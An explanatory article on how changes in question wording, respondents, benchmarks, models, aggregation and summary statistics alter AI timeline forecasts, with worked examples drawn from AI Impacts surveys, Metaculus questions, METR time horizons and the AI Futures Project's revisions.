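# Comparing AI Capability and Risk Forecasts When the Methods Behind Them Change

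## What a forecast consists of and what can change between two versions

An AI forecast is a statement about when artificial intelligence will reach a defined level of ability, how quickly it will get there, or how likely it is to cause a defined harm. Academics, nonprofits and forecasting websites produce these forecasts. Many issue a new version every year or quarter, and the websites update theirs whenever a participant changes an answer. The forecast date sometimes moves closer because AI is speeding up, and officials, investors and journalists tend to assume this is the reason. But the date can also shift by years because forecasters reword the question, ask different people, use harder tests or rebuild a model, even if they have learned nothing new about AI.

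### Five kinds of forecast

Expert surveys put the same questions to many AI researchers and combine the answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers from October 2023. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

Forecasting platforms are websites where anyone can enter a probability and change it at any time, and which display a running combination of all the entries. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) is a question on one such platform, Metaculus. One copy of the page shows 1,741 forecasters and a combined estimate of July 2032.

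To extrapolate a capability measurement, a group tests successive AI models, plots their scores against the models' release dates and extends the trend line. A widely quoted example is the time horizon from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each of its software tasks, fits a curve of an AI's success rate against that time, and finds the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5, this is about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The horizon has grown exponentially, so forecasters can project it using a single number, its doubling time.

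Quantitative timelines models are sets of equations for the drivers of AI progress, such as computing power, human research labor and the help that AI gives to AI research. A computer runs them forward many times with different parameter values. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, maintains one. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), executive director Daniel Kokotajlo put the median arrival of an "Automated Coder" in mid 2028. An Automated Coder is AI that a leading company would keep even if that meant laying off all its human software engineers.

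A risk probability is an estimate of how likely a harm is. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) estimated the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. They gave one estimate for a catastrophe from any cause and another for one directly caused by AI.

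### From a distribution to a single year

A careful forecaster works with a probability distribution, which gives, for every future year, the probability that the milestone (the defined event being forecast) will have happened by then. The single year in the headline summarizes that distribution, which can be done in several ways.

Suppose a forecaster at the start of 2027 imagines ten equally likely futures. The milestone arrives in 2028 in three of them, in 2030 in one, in 2032 in two, and in 2036, 2040, 2048 and 2068 in one each.

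The mode is the most likely single year, here 2028. The median is the year by which the probability reaches 50%, here 2032, because the milestone arrives by the end of 2030 in four of the ten futures and by the end of 2032 in six. The mean is the average of the ten dates, here 2037. Percentiles generalize the median. The 10th percentile is the year by which the probability reaches 10% (2028), and the 90th is the year by which it reaches 90% (2048). The 25th and 75th percentiles are also called the lower and upper quartiles.

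So "2028", "2032" and "2037" all accurately describe the same opinion. A newspaper that prints the mode one year and the median the next reports a four-year delay that no one forecast. The AI Futures Project pointed out in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that several outlets did something similar in January 2026, when they compared the old mode from *AI 2027* with new medians.

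The three averages differ because the distribution has a long right tail. This is normal for arrival dates, since an event that has not happened yet cannot arrive before today but can arrive arbitrarily late. The AI Futures Project gave a further reason in reply to a reader: computing power and human research labor grow more slowly the further ahead one projects, so a forecaster who moves to later dates must also spread the uncertainty over more years. The forecast on the Metaculus question is skewed in the same way. Its lower quartile, in November 2027, is less than five years before the median, and its upper quartile, in December 2041, is more than nine years after it.

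The tail affects the mean more than it affects the mode or the median. If the last of the ten futures brings the milestone in 2108 instead of 2068, the mean moves from 2037 to 2041, while the mode and the median don't change. Metaculus forecasters place 1.4% of their probability after the year 2199, which makes the mean more than two years later than if that 1.4% were at the median. If a forecast gives any probability to "never", the mean has no finite value. This is a good reason to quote medians, but it helps to have a couple of percentiles as well, because two forecasts with the same median can give very different probabilities for next year.

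### Method and evidence

We can write a forecast as F(m, e), the result of applying a method m to a body of evidence e. The evidence is everything the forecaster knows about AI and the world when making the forecast. The method is everything else that determines the published number, and it has six parts.

- The question, including the exact milestone and any conditions. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the 50% date was 2047 when the question was about all tasks and 2116 when it was about all occupations.
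- The respondents. The same team drew 738 researchers from two publication venues in 2022, and 2,778 from six in 2023.
- The tests. For mostly the same AI models since 2023, METR (2026) found a doubling time of 165 days on its old task suite and infrastructure and 131 days on the new.
- The model, meaning the equations and curve fits that lead from raw observations to a projection. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data and found that taking account of failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%, though doubling times barely move.
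- The aggregation, or rule that turns many individual forecasts into one. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each respondent's three answers and averaged the curves, whereas the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* takes the median of the individual medians.
- The number quoted. Besides the mode, median, mean and percentiles, this can be a model's output with every parameter set to its median value (which can land well away from the median of all the model's runs), or an all-things-considered forecast, in which forecasters adjust the model's output by their own judgment.

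The distinction between m and e is sometimes unclear, especially when a forecast changes because of an argument. In February 2025 Kokotajlo moved his median for artificial general intelligence from 2027 to 2028. He said the main reason was an argument two colleagues had been developing about the gaps between benchmark scores and real work. An argument is a new way to reason from known facts, so this looks like a change in m. But he added that he probably found it convincing because events, such as a slowdown in pretraining, had already shaped his intuitions, and events belong to e. The notation can't determine how much of the one-year shift to attribute to each. Most revisions are easier to classify, because a new task suite or aggregation rule leaves a public record.

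As AI improves, existing tests become too easy to measure it well, so news about AI often forces a change of method at the same time. Since May 2026 METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In the full title of a later METR post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The largest changes in method are therefore likely to come when readers most want a clean comparison.

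A revision is a forecast that replaces or updates an earlier one from the same source. Evidential change is the part of a revision due to new information about AI or the world (a change in e). Methodological change is the part due to a different question, sample, test, model, aggregation rule or summary number (a change in m). Some revisions deliberately keep part of m fixed. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an expert panel's new answers to a question the panel had first answered in the summer of 2025.

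A vintage is a forecast or data series exactly as it stood on a given date. Comparing two versions requires a vintage of each. The copy of the Metaculus page that shows July 2032 is undated, so it cannot serve as a vintage. A copy at Longterm Wiki that shows September 2032 can, because it was fetched on a known date, 15 March 2026. METR corrected a calculation mistake in its horizons on 3 March 2026, so people who downloaded its data in February and in April may have different values for the same AI models. If no one kept a vintage, someone has to reconstruct it. The AI Futures Project lists Kokotajlo's 2018 median as 2070, but he entered a 30% chance by 2040 on Metaculus that year, and the 2070 figure is a later guess at the median someone with that forecast would have given.

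### Movement without news, and news without movement

A simple example shows how a forecast date can mislead in both directions. Suppose that in January 2027 a forecaster measures the time horizon of the best AI model at 16 hours. This measurement is the evidence. The forecaster assumes that the horizon doubles every six months and that AI will automate coding once it reaches 1,024 hours. The threshold is part of the method. Going from 16 to 1,024 hours takes six doublings, or three years, so the forecast is January 2030.

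Now the forecaster rereads the definition of the milestone and decides that 4,096 hours is a more sensible threshold. Reaching it from the same 16 hours takes eight doublings, so the forecast moves to January 2031, even though nothing about AI has changed.

Suppose instead that, later in the same month, a company releases a model with a horizon of 64 hours, and the forecaster adopts the higher threshold in the same revision. Getting from 64 to 4,096 hours still takes six doublings, so the forecast remains January 2030. A reader who looks only at the date will conclude that nothing happened, although AI is a year ahead of what the forecaster expected.

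| | Evidence: 16 hours | Evidence: 64 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Method: threshold of 1,024 hours | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| Method: threshold of 4,096 hours | January 2031 | January 2030 |

Forecasters normally publish the top left cell and then, some months later, the bottom right one. Readers want to know how much of the difference between the two published dates comes from news and how much from the change in method. To work that out, someone has to compute at least one of the other two cells.

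In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in August that their dates had become only slightly earlier, although they had changed both their model and their evidence base. The two changes could each have had a small effect, or they could have had large effects that largely cancelled out.

All this would be a technicality if people treated forecasts as rough opinions. They treat them as news. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) described in November how the most extreme warnings about rogue superintelligence had moved from perhaps a decade away to the next few years. In this instance there was real news behind the shift. METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic and concluded that its AI development, as measured by test scores, was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous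 years. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, named that report as the biggest single source of their own move to much earlier dates. They also did what most forecasters leave out, and ran their existing model on the new evidence, keeping only those runs that matched METR's estimate. It too gave a date in 2027. (The runs that match are a thin slice, since even the most aggressive version of the model had put less than 4% on so large a speedup.)

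Even a purely evidential change can come from old evidence. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought that many of the November revisions were people "fixing their failure to update previously", because AI companies had been describing their internal pace for some time. If so, e had changed months earlier, and the forecasters were late in recomputing F.

When several forecasts move together, they are often responding to a shared source rather than independently confirming each other. The original AI Futures Model took METR's time horizons as an input, and the Forecasting Research Institute has asked its panel to predict METR's horizons directly. A new task suite is a change of method for METR, but its results look like new evidence to forecasters who rely on them. A single decision about which tasks to include can therefore move several forecasts in the same direction,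 even if the forecasters never spoke to each other.

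## Changes in the milestone, the conditions and the number quoted

The old and new versions of a forecast are often about different things, which is worth checking before asking why the forecast moved. The forecasters may have redefined the event, added an assumption, or chosen a different number to summarize the distribution.

### Coders, researchers and top experts

The AI Futures Project has built its forecasts around several milestones since April 2025. From easiest to hardest, they are:

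| Milestone | What the AI must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering |
| Superhuman coder (SC) | Fully automate research engineering, the programming side of AI research |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would sooner rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI |
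| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Match or beat the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | In the project's own charts, the same as TED-AI |

The wording for superhuman coder comes from a commenter's paraphrase on the newsletter Interconnects. In August 2026, the project itself described the milestone as similar to Automated Coder but somewhat stronger. This fits the definitions, because the full automation in superhuman coder leaves human engineers with nothing to do, whereas under Automated Coder a company forced to choose between its AIs and its engineers might keep the AIs even if the engineers were still better at some jobs.

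*AI 2027* used "superhuman coder" as its milestone, and the model that the project released in December 2025 used "Automated Coder". The new milestone is slightly easier to reach, so the change alone should have made the forecast dates slightly earlier. The dates moved later instead, so the new milestone, if anything, made the delay look smaller than it was.

The headline milestone became harder again in November 2026, when Lifland and colleagues led with SAR. Kokotajlo's headline date moved about a year earlier, from mid 2028 (for AC, in April) to some time in 2027 (for SAR, in November), but this understates the change in his forecast because SAR is harder than AC. In August he had given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Zvi quotes Lifland as saying his own SAR median had been around 2030, so Lifland's forecast moved by about three years.

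TED-AI has more than one wording even within the November update. In one place it is AI that can automate all white-collar work, and in another it is AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. Read literally, the second sets a much higher bar, because most white-collar work doesn't require a top expert and "virtually all tasks" would include surgery and plumbing. Both wordings presumably refer to the same milestone, but surveys that used different ones could easily get different answers.

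The project reserves the word "superintelligence" for a milestone later and higher than TED-AI, but *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies it to TED-AI, and Zvi applies it even to SAR. Tadepalli's main objection is about the step from SAR to TED-AI. METR's report on Anthropic is evidence about how soon AI will automate AI research, but not about whether progress beyond that point depends on other things, such as collecting data in fields outside AI, as many people with long timelines think. Zvi expects the step from SAR to TED-AI to be quick, because an AI that can do AI research will build better AIs. Converting a date for SAR into a date for TED-AI therefore means taking a side in this dispute.

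Forecasters often convert a forecast for one milestone into a forecast for another. In April 2025 Lifland's median for superhuman coder was 2030, and he added a year to get his median for AGI. The AI Futures Project's January 2026 chart of Kokotajlo's AGI medians draws on statements about several milestones. The entries for 2018 and early 2020 start from probabilities for human-level machine intelligence. The November 2020 entry comes from a remark about the "point of no return", the November 2023 entry from an estimate of when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs, and the April 2025 entry from a median for the "intelligence explosion".

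The fastest drop in that series, from 2050 to 2030 within 2020, occurs exactly where the milestone changes from human-level intelligence to the point of no return. The 2050 date is also a guess made later, like the 2070 date for 2018, whereas the 2030 date is one Kokotajlo stated. Most of the drop was probably still a real change of mind, because Kokotajlo later recalled that his "AI timelines median" in August 2021 was about 2029, but the chart alone is not enough to establish that.

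News articles mix milestones more freely. Mother Jones began its November article with three quotations. Kokotajlo expected the intelligence explosion in 2027. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. The quotations are about different events and express different degrees of confidence. Together they are good evidence that people in AI safety have become more alarmed, which was the article's point, but they can't be combined into a timeline.

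### Two Metaculus questions about general AI

Metaculus questions have written resolution criteria, which ought to prevent this kind of confusion, but many people quote a question's title without reading the criteria.

The site has two long-running questions with similar names. The easier one is Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). To resolve it, a single unified system must do four things:

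- pass a Turing test of the type that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a multiple-choice test that requires some knowledge of the world
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
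- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play

An older copy of this question's page, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, defines "an artificial general intelligence" by these same four tasks. Metaculus later changed the title to "weakly general AI". The right comparison today for a "Metaculus AGI forecast" in notes from early 2020 is therefore the weakly general AI question, even though the other question sounds more like AGI.

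That other question, which Metaculus opened in August 2020, is about the first "general AI system" and sets a much harder milestone. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to identify the machine, score highly on a broad exam benchmark and a programming benchmark, and have the robotic skills to assemble a complicated model car from instructions. An AI that could replace every office worker would still fail if it couldn't assemble the car. TED-AI could therefore arrive years before this question resolves, although people call both AGI.

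On the available numbers, the difference in criteria shifts the median by roughly three to five years, depending on which copies of the two pages one compares. One undated copy of the weakly general AI page has 1,663 forecasters and a median of 2 May 2027, with the middle half of the probability between December 2025 and May 2030. For the general AI question, Metaculus had a median of April 2030 when 1,499 people had made forecasts. The median was September 2032, with about 1,800 forecasters, in the copy that Longterm Wiki fetched in March 2026. The number of forecasters normally only goes up, so it can be used to roughly date undated copies. The crowd's median seems to have moved more than two years later between these two copies.

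Both questions are still open in all these copies, and they may resolve well after AI systems gain the abilities the questions are meant to track. For example, a modern system can easily reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics, but the criterion also limits the use of SAT exams as training data, and a company that trains on a large part of the internet has no reason to leave them out. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?*, an article that summarizes the criteria, omits this limit, so its readers could reasonably wonder why the question hasn't been resolved.

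Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), a question about a Turing test competition, closed in March 2025 with the result "Ambiguous". The weakly general AI question needs only a test of the same type, so it can still resolve, but someone will have to decide which tests qualify.

Both questions allow for such decisions. In the older text of the easier question, a demonstration or a credible statement by the developers is enough, and the question's author and two AI experts vote if there is a dispute. For the general AI question, a vote by a committee with the same make-up is a separate, third way to resolve the question. Forecasters on either question are therefore partly predicting what three people will decide. They are also partly predicting when a developer will go public, because the resolution date is the day someone publicly describes the system. The AI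 Futures Project's milestones don't require public disclosure, so an AI company could have an Automated Coder for months before anyone outside knew.

### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one thing assuming another happens. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives the example of how likely a stock market crash would be if the Democrats won the next election. Many AI timelines are also conditional, but people often leave out the condition when they quote them.

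Until August 2026 the AI Futures Project had not settled whether its dates were conditional. Its supplementary materials implied that the forecasts allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down, but the authors admitted that they hadn't thought much about this and that some of them had explicitly assumed the opposite. They decided that later forecasts would assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, and they edited the supplementary materials to match. The earlier forecasts still mix the two assumptions, and the edited materials no longer show what readers of those forecasts had been told.

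In November Lifland and colleagues worded the condition differently, as "no substantial deliberate slowdown". This is a little weaker because it allows small slowdowns and accidental ones, such as a war that cuts off the supply of chips. A weaker condition should give slightly later dates, but the November dates were much earlier, so the change of wording can't explain the move.

Conditional and unconditional forecasts can differ greatly. Suppose that at the start of 2027 a forecaster gives the probabilities in the second column below for reaching a milestone if nobody slows AI down, and that a slowdown would delay the milestone until after 2032. Each unconditional probability is then the conditional probability multiplied by the chance that there is no slowdown.

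| By the end of | No slowdown | 30% chance of a slowdown | 40% chance of a slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 30% | 21% | 18% |
| 2028 | 50% | 35% | 30% |
| 2029 | 62% | 43% | 37% |
| 2030 | 72% | 50% | 43% |
| 2031 | 80% | 56% | 48% |
| 2032 | 86% | 60% | 52% |

The conditional median is the end of 2028. With a 30% chance of a slowdown, the unconditional median is the end of 2030, because the conditional probability has to reach 0.5 / 0.7, or about 71%, before the unconditional one reaches 50%. The same person can therefore truthfully give two medians two years apart.

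News about a possible slowdown also affects the two medians differently. If an international agreement looks more likely and the chance of a slowdown rises from 30% to 40%, the unconditional median moves into 2032, while the conditional median doesn't change. If that chance is 50% or more, the unconditional median depends almost entirely on how long the slowdown would last.

This may account for some apparent disagreements. Lifland and colleagues think SAR will likely arrive in 2027 if there is no slowdown. Zvi disagrees, and puts the probability of SAR in 2027 "under 50%", though not far under. Suppose their "likely" means 60%, and Zvi's number includes a 30% chance of a slowdown early enough to prevent SAR that year. Their view then implies an unconditional probability of 42%, which fits Zvi's description. Zvi may well have had the same condition in mind, in which case the disagreement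 is real, but the two published statements are compatible either way.

Astral Codex Ten also raises a subtler problem with conditional forecasts in general. People usually want to know what the condition would cause, and a conditional probability doesn't tell them that. This matters for AI because governments are more likely to slow it down when progress is fast. Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures and that, without a slowdown, the milestone would arrive in 2028 in 60 of them and in 2035 in the other 40. Governments slow AI down in 30 of the 2028 futures and in none of the 2035 ones. That leaves 70 futures without a slowdown, 30 with the milestone in 2028 and 40 with it in 2035, so the median "conditional on no slowdown" is 2035, even though the median would be 2028 if governments never slowed AI down.

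The August wording, "as fast as is technically feasible", is closer to what would happen if nobody intervened in AI development, and that is probably what the project means in both updates. A forecast on that condition is also more useful to a government deciding whether to intervene. The project team chose it because they thought it more informative than a forecast that also depends on guesses about how likely various slowdowns are.

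The no-slowdown condition is easy to leave out, and the forecasters sometimes leave it out themselves. The full title of the November update includes the words "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" but doesn't mention a slowdown. Neither does the sentence by Kokotajlo that Mother Jones quoted. The same update urges the industry to pause. If the companies did so and 2027 passed without an intelligence explosion, a reader who knew only the title would count the forecast as wrong.

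### The press reports of January 2026

The best-documented mix-up over the number quoted began on 31 December 2025, when the AI Futures Project published its new model. In the following weeks, several newspapers reported that the expert behind *AI 2027* now predicted a later date for the end of the world.

The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The story spread widely. The Irish Examiner used almost the same headline, *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, and the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 retold the Guardian's report as *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* (roughly, "The end is coming later, AI won't destroy the world soon"). The dates that had moved were those for automated coding and superintelligence. The new model has no date for the destruction of humanity,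 as Antena 3 mentions further down in its report.

The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* mixes up different kinds of estimates. It correctly describes 2027 as the year the group had thought most likely for AI to automate coding, then quotes Kokotajlo's own estimate of "around 2030". It also reports that the updated model predicts autonomous coding in the 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, and sums all this up as a delay of about three years. But 2027 is a mode, Kokotajlo's 2030 is an informal summary of his personal view, and 2034 is the output of a single run of the model using another author's settings.

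On 27 January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a correction that identified three kinds of mistake in press coverage. Some articles, including those in the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror, implied that the authors had once been confident of 2027. Several, including the Guardian's and the Independent's, compared the old mode with the new model's output at median parameters, and the Washington Post also compared that mode with Kokotajlo's new medians. The third mistake was to present the run that opened the model's website as Kokotajlo's view, when it used Lifland's parameters. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder at the time was late 2029.

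The Japanese article *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* ("Will AGI come in 2031 and superintelligence in 2034?"; 一色, 2026) gave more precise dates, which appear to come from the same run. They were May 2031 for an Automated Coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. The article called them representative values from a probabilistic model, but its title used the Automated Coder date as a date for AGI. It described the change as a delay of about four years.

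The correction includes enough data to redo the comparison fairly. The project plots a year given without a month at the middle of that year, so "2028" is plotted as mid-2028.

| What is compared | Old | New | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coding: most likely year, then the default run | 2027 | May 2031 | about 4 years |
| Superintelligence: scenario date, then the default run | late 2027 | July 2034 | over 6 years |
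| AGI: Kokotajlo's median both times | 2028 | December 2030 | about 2½ years |
| AGI: Lifland's median both times | 2031 | January 2035 | about 3½ years |

The Independent's "about three years" was roughly right, by luck. Both authors had moved to later dates, and by a similar amount. The coverage misled people about the starting point and the end point. Readers would have concluded that Kokotajlo used to expect superintelligence in 2027 and now expected it in 2034, but neither date was his median.

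The reporters had some excuse, as the authors admitted that the comparison was tricky to get right "since we didn't report our new mode or old medians very prominently". However, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated" in April 2025, and a note added to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) on 22 November 2025 explained that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were "somewhat longer". But the note gives no figure for those medians, so a journalist in a hurry looking for an old number to compare with the new one would have found 2027.

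After the articles came out, the project switched the website to open with Kokotajlo's parameters, which was sensible because he is the author people ask about. Anyone who records the site's default date each month will therefore have logged a jump in early 2026 that reflects no change in anyone's opinion.

### Why a run at median parameters is not the median

The authors warned in their correction that the default run, "the model's prediction with median parameters", sometimes differs significantly from the median, though the description makes them sound the same.

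A Monte Carlo simulation runs the model thousands of times with randomly drawn parameter values to produce a distribution of dates. The median of those dates is the model's median. A shortcut is to run the model once with every parameter set to its own median.

Suppose that in January 2027 two stages of work remain, one after the other. Each takes 1, 2 or 5 years with equal probability, and the two are independent. The median for each stage is 2 years, so the run at median parameters takes 4 years and ends in January 2031. There are nine equally likely combinations, with these totals in years:

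| | Second stage takes 1 | Second stage takes 2 | Second stage takes 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage takes 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| First stage takes 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| First stage takes 5 | 6 | 7 | 10 |

In order, the totals are 2, 3, 3, 4, 6, 6, 7, 7 and 10. The middle one is 6, so the median of the runs is January 2033, two years later than the run at median parameters. A run finishes within 4 years only if neither stage takes 5. Each stage has a two-thirds chance of taking less than 5 years, but the chance that both do is four ninths, which is less than half.

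The error doesn't always go in this direction. If each stage took 1, 4 or 5 years, the run at median parameters would take 8 years and the median of the runs would be 6. If only one parameter were uncertain, and higher values always meant later dates, the two methods would agree. With dozens of parameters, there is no simple way to guess the size or sign of the gap without running the full simulation.

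The gap is sometimes small. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave two dates for SAR from one of their simple extrapolations, July 2027 and September 2027. The only difference was whether they accounted for uncertainty in the parameters.

Even a properly simulated median may not be what the forecaster believes. In January 2026, Lifland's all-things-considered median for an Automated Coder was about a year and a half later than his model's output, while his median for TED-AI was about a year and a half earlier. He thought the model was too slow after coding automation because it left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. The model's interval between the two milestones was therefore about three years longer than Lifland's. Combining either date from the model with the other from Lifland would give an interval about a year and a half longer than his own.

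Rounding can also matter when revisions are small. Kokotajlo gave his AGI median as "around 2030" in November 2025 and as December 2030 in January 2026. The project plots these as 2030.5 and 2030.95, so the chart shows a delay of more than five months that could be entirely due to rounding.

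## Changes in who is asked and how answers are combined

A group's forecast can change even if the milestone, the conditions and the type of summary statistic stay the same, because different people may have answered or the organizers may have combined the answers by a different rule. Both effects are easiest to see in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. The Berkeley research group AI Impacts has run the survey four times and has published enough of the data for outsiders to recalculate the results.

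### Four rounds of one survey

In every round, AI Impacts wrote to researchers who had recently published at leading machine-learning venues. It asked when machines will be able to outperform human workers at every task ("high-level machine intelligence") and in every occupation ("full automation of labor").

| Round | Who received an invitation | Responses | 50% date, tasks | 50% date, occupations |
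|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| Summer 2022 | A random half of the authors at the same two conferences | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | Authors at six venues | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | Authors at the same six venues | 2,052 | 2042 | 2098 |

The dates for the first three rounds come from Grace and colleagues, and the 2016 response count comes from *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). The figures for the fourth round come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), by the Hungarian news site Portfolio. AI Impacts published that round only in September 2026, so the newest point in the series shows what researchers thought 21 months earlier. Plotting it at its publication date would make opinion seem to change more slowly than it did.

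Fewer people contributed to each date than the response counts suggest, because AI Impacts keeps the survey short by giving most questions to a random subset of respondents. In the 2023 survey, 1,714 people answered the tasks question and 774 answered the occupations question. In 2016, the numbers were 259 and 97.

Most people invited to these surveys don't reply. In 2023 AI Impacts collected 20,066 email addresses, of which 1,607 failed. It got responses from 15% of the rest. It had offered everyone a $50 reward after finding that this substantially raised the response rate in a pilot group. The rate had been somewhat higher in 2016, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, and it fell to 10% in 2024. The 2024 analysis also excluded 472 of the 2,052 respondents, nearly a quarter, because they had been invited by mistake. The 2023 paper doesn't mention such a step in describing its data preparation.

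The same recruitment rule can reach a different population over time. According to Portfolio, the survey's authors think that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. If these researchers expect earlier dates than academics do, the average moves later as their share of the sample falls, which hides some of the real change in opinion.

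### From three answers to one date

AI Impacts turns the answers into a date in four steps.

1. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. A random half say in how many years they would give the milestone a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance. The other half give the probability that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years (10, 20 and 50 for occupations).
2. The analysts fit a gamma distribution to each respondent's three points. Its cumulative curve starts at zero today and climbs toward 100%, and two parameters determine its shape. The analysts pick the parameters that make the squared gaps between the curve's probabilities and the respondent's as small as possible.
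3. They average the curves. If Fᵢ(t) is respondent i's fitted probability that the milestone arrives within t years, the group's curve is G(t) = (F₁(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n.
4. The headline date is the year in which G reaches 50%.

So 2047 is not the date given by the median respondent. It is the year by which the respondents' probabilities average 50%.

Averaging the years instead of the probabilities would let a few very large answers dominate the result. Tom Adamczewski's *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) tabulates the raw answers from 2023. Among people who gave a year for a 50% chance on the tasks question, the median answer was 20 years and the mean was 1,310 years. Some respondents wrote "never", which the analysts recorded as 100 million years. When the analysts average probabilities, they count a "never" as a probability of zero.

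The raw answers also show how much the published dates depend on the fitted curves. In the half of the sample that gave probabilities, the average for the tasks question was 18% within 10 years, 35% within 20 and 55% within 40. A straight line between the last two points reaches 50% after about 35 years, and the fitted curves reach it after 34, so the curves hardly matter here. For occupations, the average in that half was only 25% at 50 years, the latest time AI Impacts asked about. The published date of 2116 is 93 years after the survey, so it depends heavily on how the analysts' curves continue beyond these respondents' answers.

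### Tasks or occupations, years or probabilities

The gap between the tasks date and the occupations date was 77 years in 2016, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. This is strange, because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that do every task better than people should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues don't know the reason but point out two other differences between the questions. Only the tasks question tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the occupations question, respondents also forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name a job they expect to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may remind people of obstacles.

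Whatever the cause, AI Impacts has two defensible answers to nearly the same question, a date for tasks and a date for occupations, and readers mostly see the tasks date. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey. Seven gave a date for at least one of the milestones, of which six gave only the tasks date and one gave both.

Some readers also misstate the survey question. The field review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) mentions the 69-year gap but describes the tasks milestone as AI that can carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That wording comes from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, and it sets a far lower bar than doing every task better and more cheaply than people can.

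The format of the answer matters too. In 2023, people who named years for given probabilities put the 50% point for all tasks 17 years away, at about 2040, while people who named probabilities for given years put it 34 years away, at about 2057. The published estimate of 2047 combines the two formats in equal parts, and nobody knows which is closer to what people believe. If AI Impacts dropped one format to shorten the survey, its headline estimate would move seven years earlier or ten years later.

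AI Impacts has kept both formats in every round. In 2016 it mistakenly used 40 years in the tasks question, where the other questions use 50, and it repeated the mistake afterward so that the answers would stay comparable.

### What Adamczewski changed

Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 answers with three changes to the calculation. He pooled the tasks and occupations questions with equal weight, since he regards them as two wordings of one question. He replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three of each respondent's points. For each year, he took the median of the respondents' probabilities instead of the mean.

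| | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions pooled, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The 2110 for occupations is from his rerun of the original settings. Grace and colleagues published 2116.)

When Adamczewski replaced all the gamma curves with flexible ones, the group's curve barely moved, apparently because errors in the individual fits cancel out across hundreds of respondents. Those errors arise because a gamma curve has only two parameters and generally can't pass through three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve turned this into 99.98%. Adamczewski informally estimated that more than 15% of the gamma fits were extremely poor.

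Using the median instead of the mean had a large effect, mostly at low and high probabilities. On every question he checked, the median gave later dates for low probabilities and earlier dates for high ones. A minority who expect the milestone soon pull the mean probability up in the early years, and a minority who think it may never happen hold it down in the later ones. The median doesn't depend on how extreme either minority's answers are. For tasks and occupations taken separately, his method and the original give nearly the same 50% dates.

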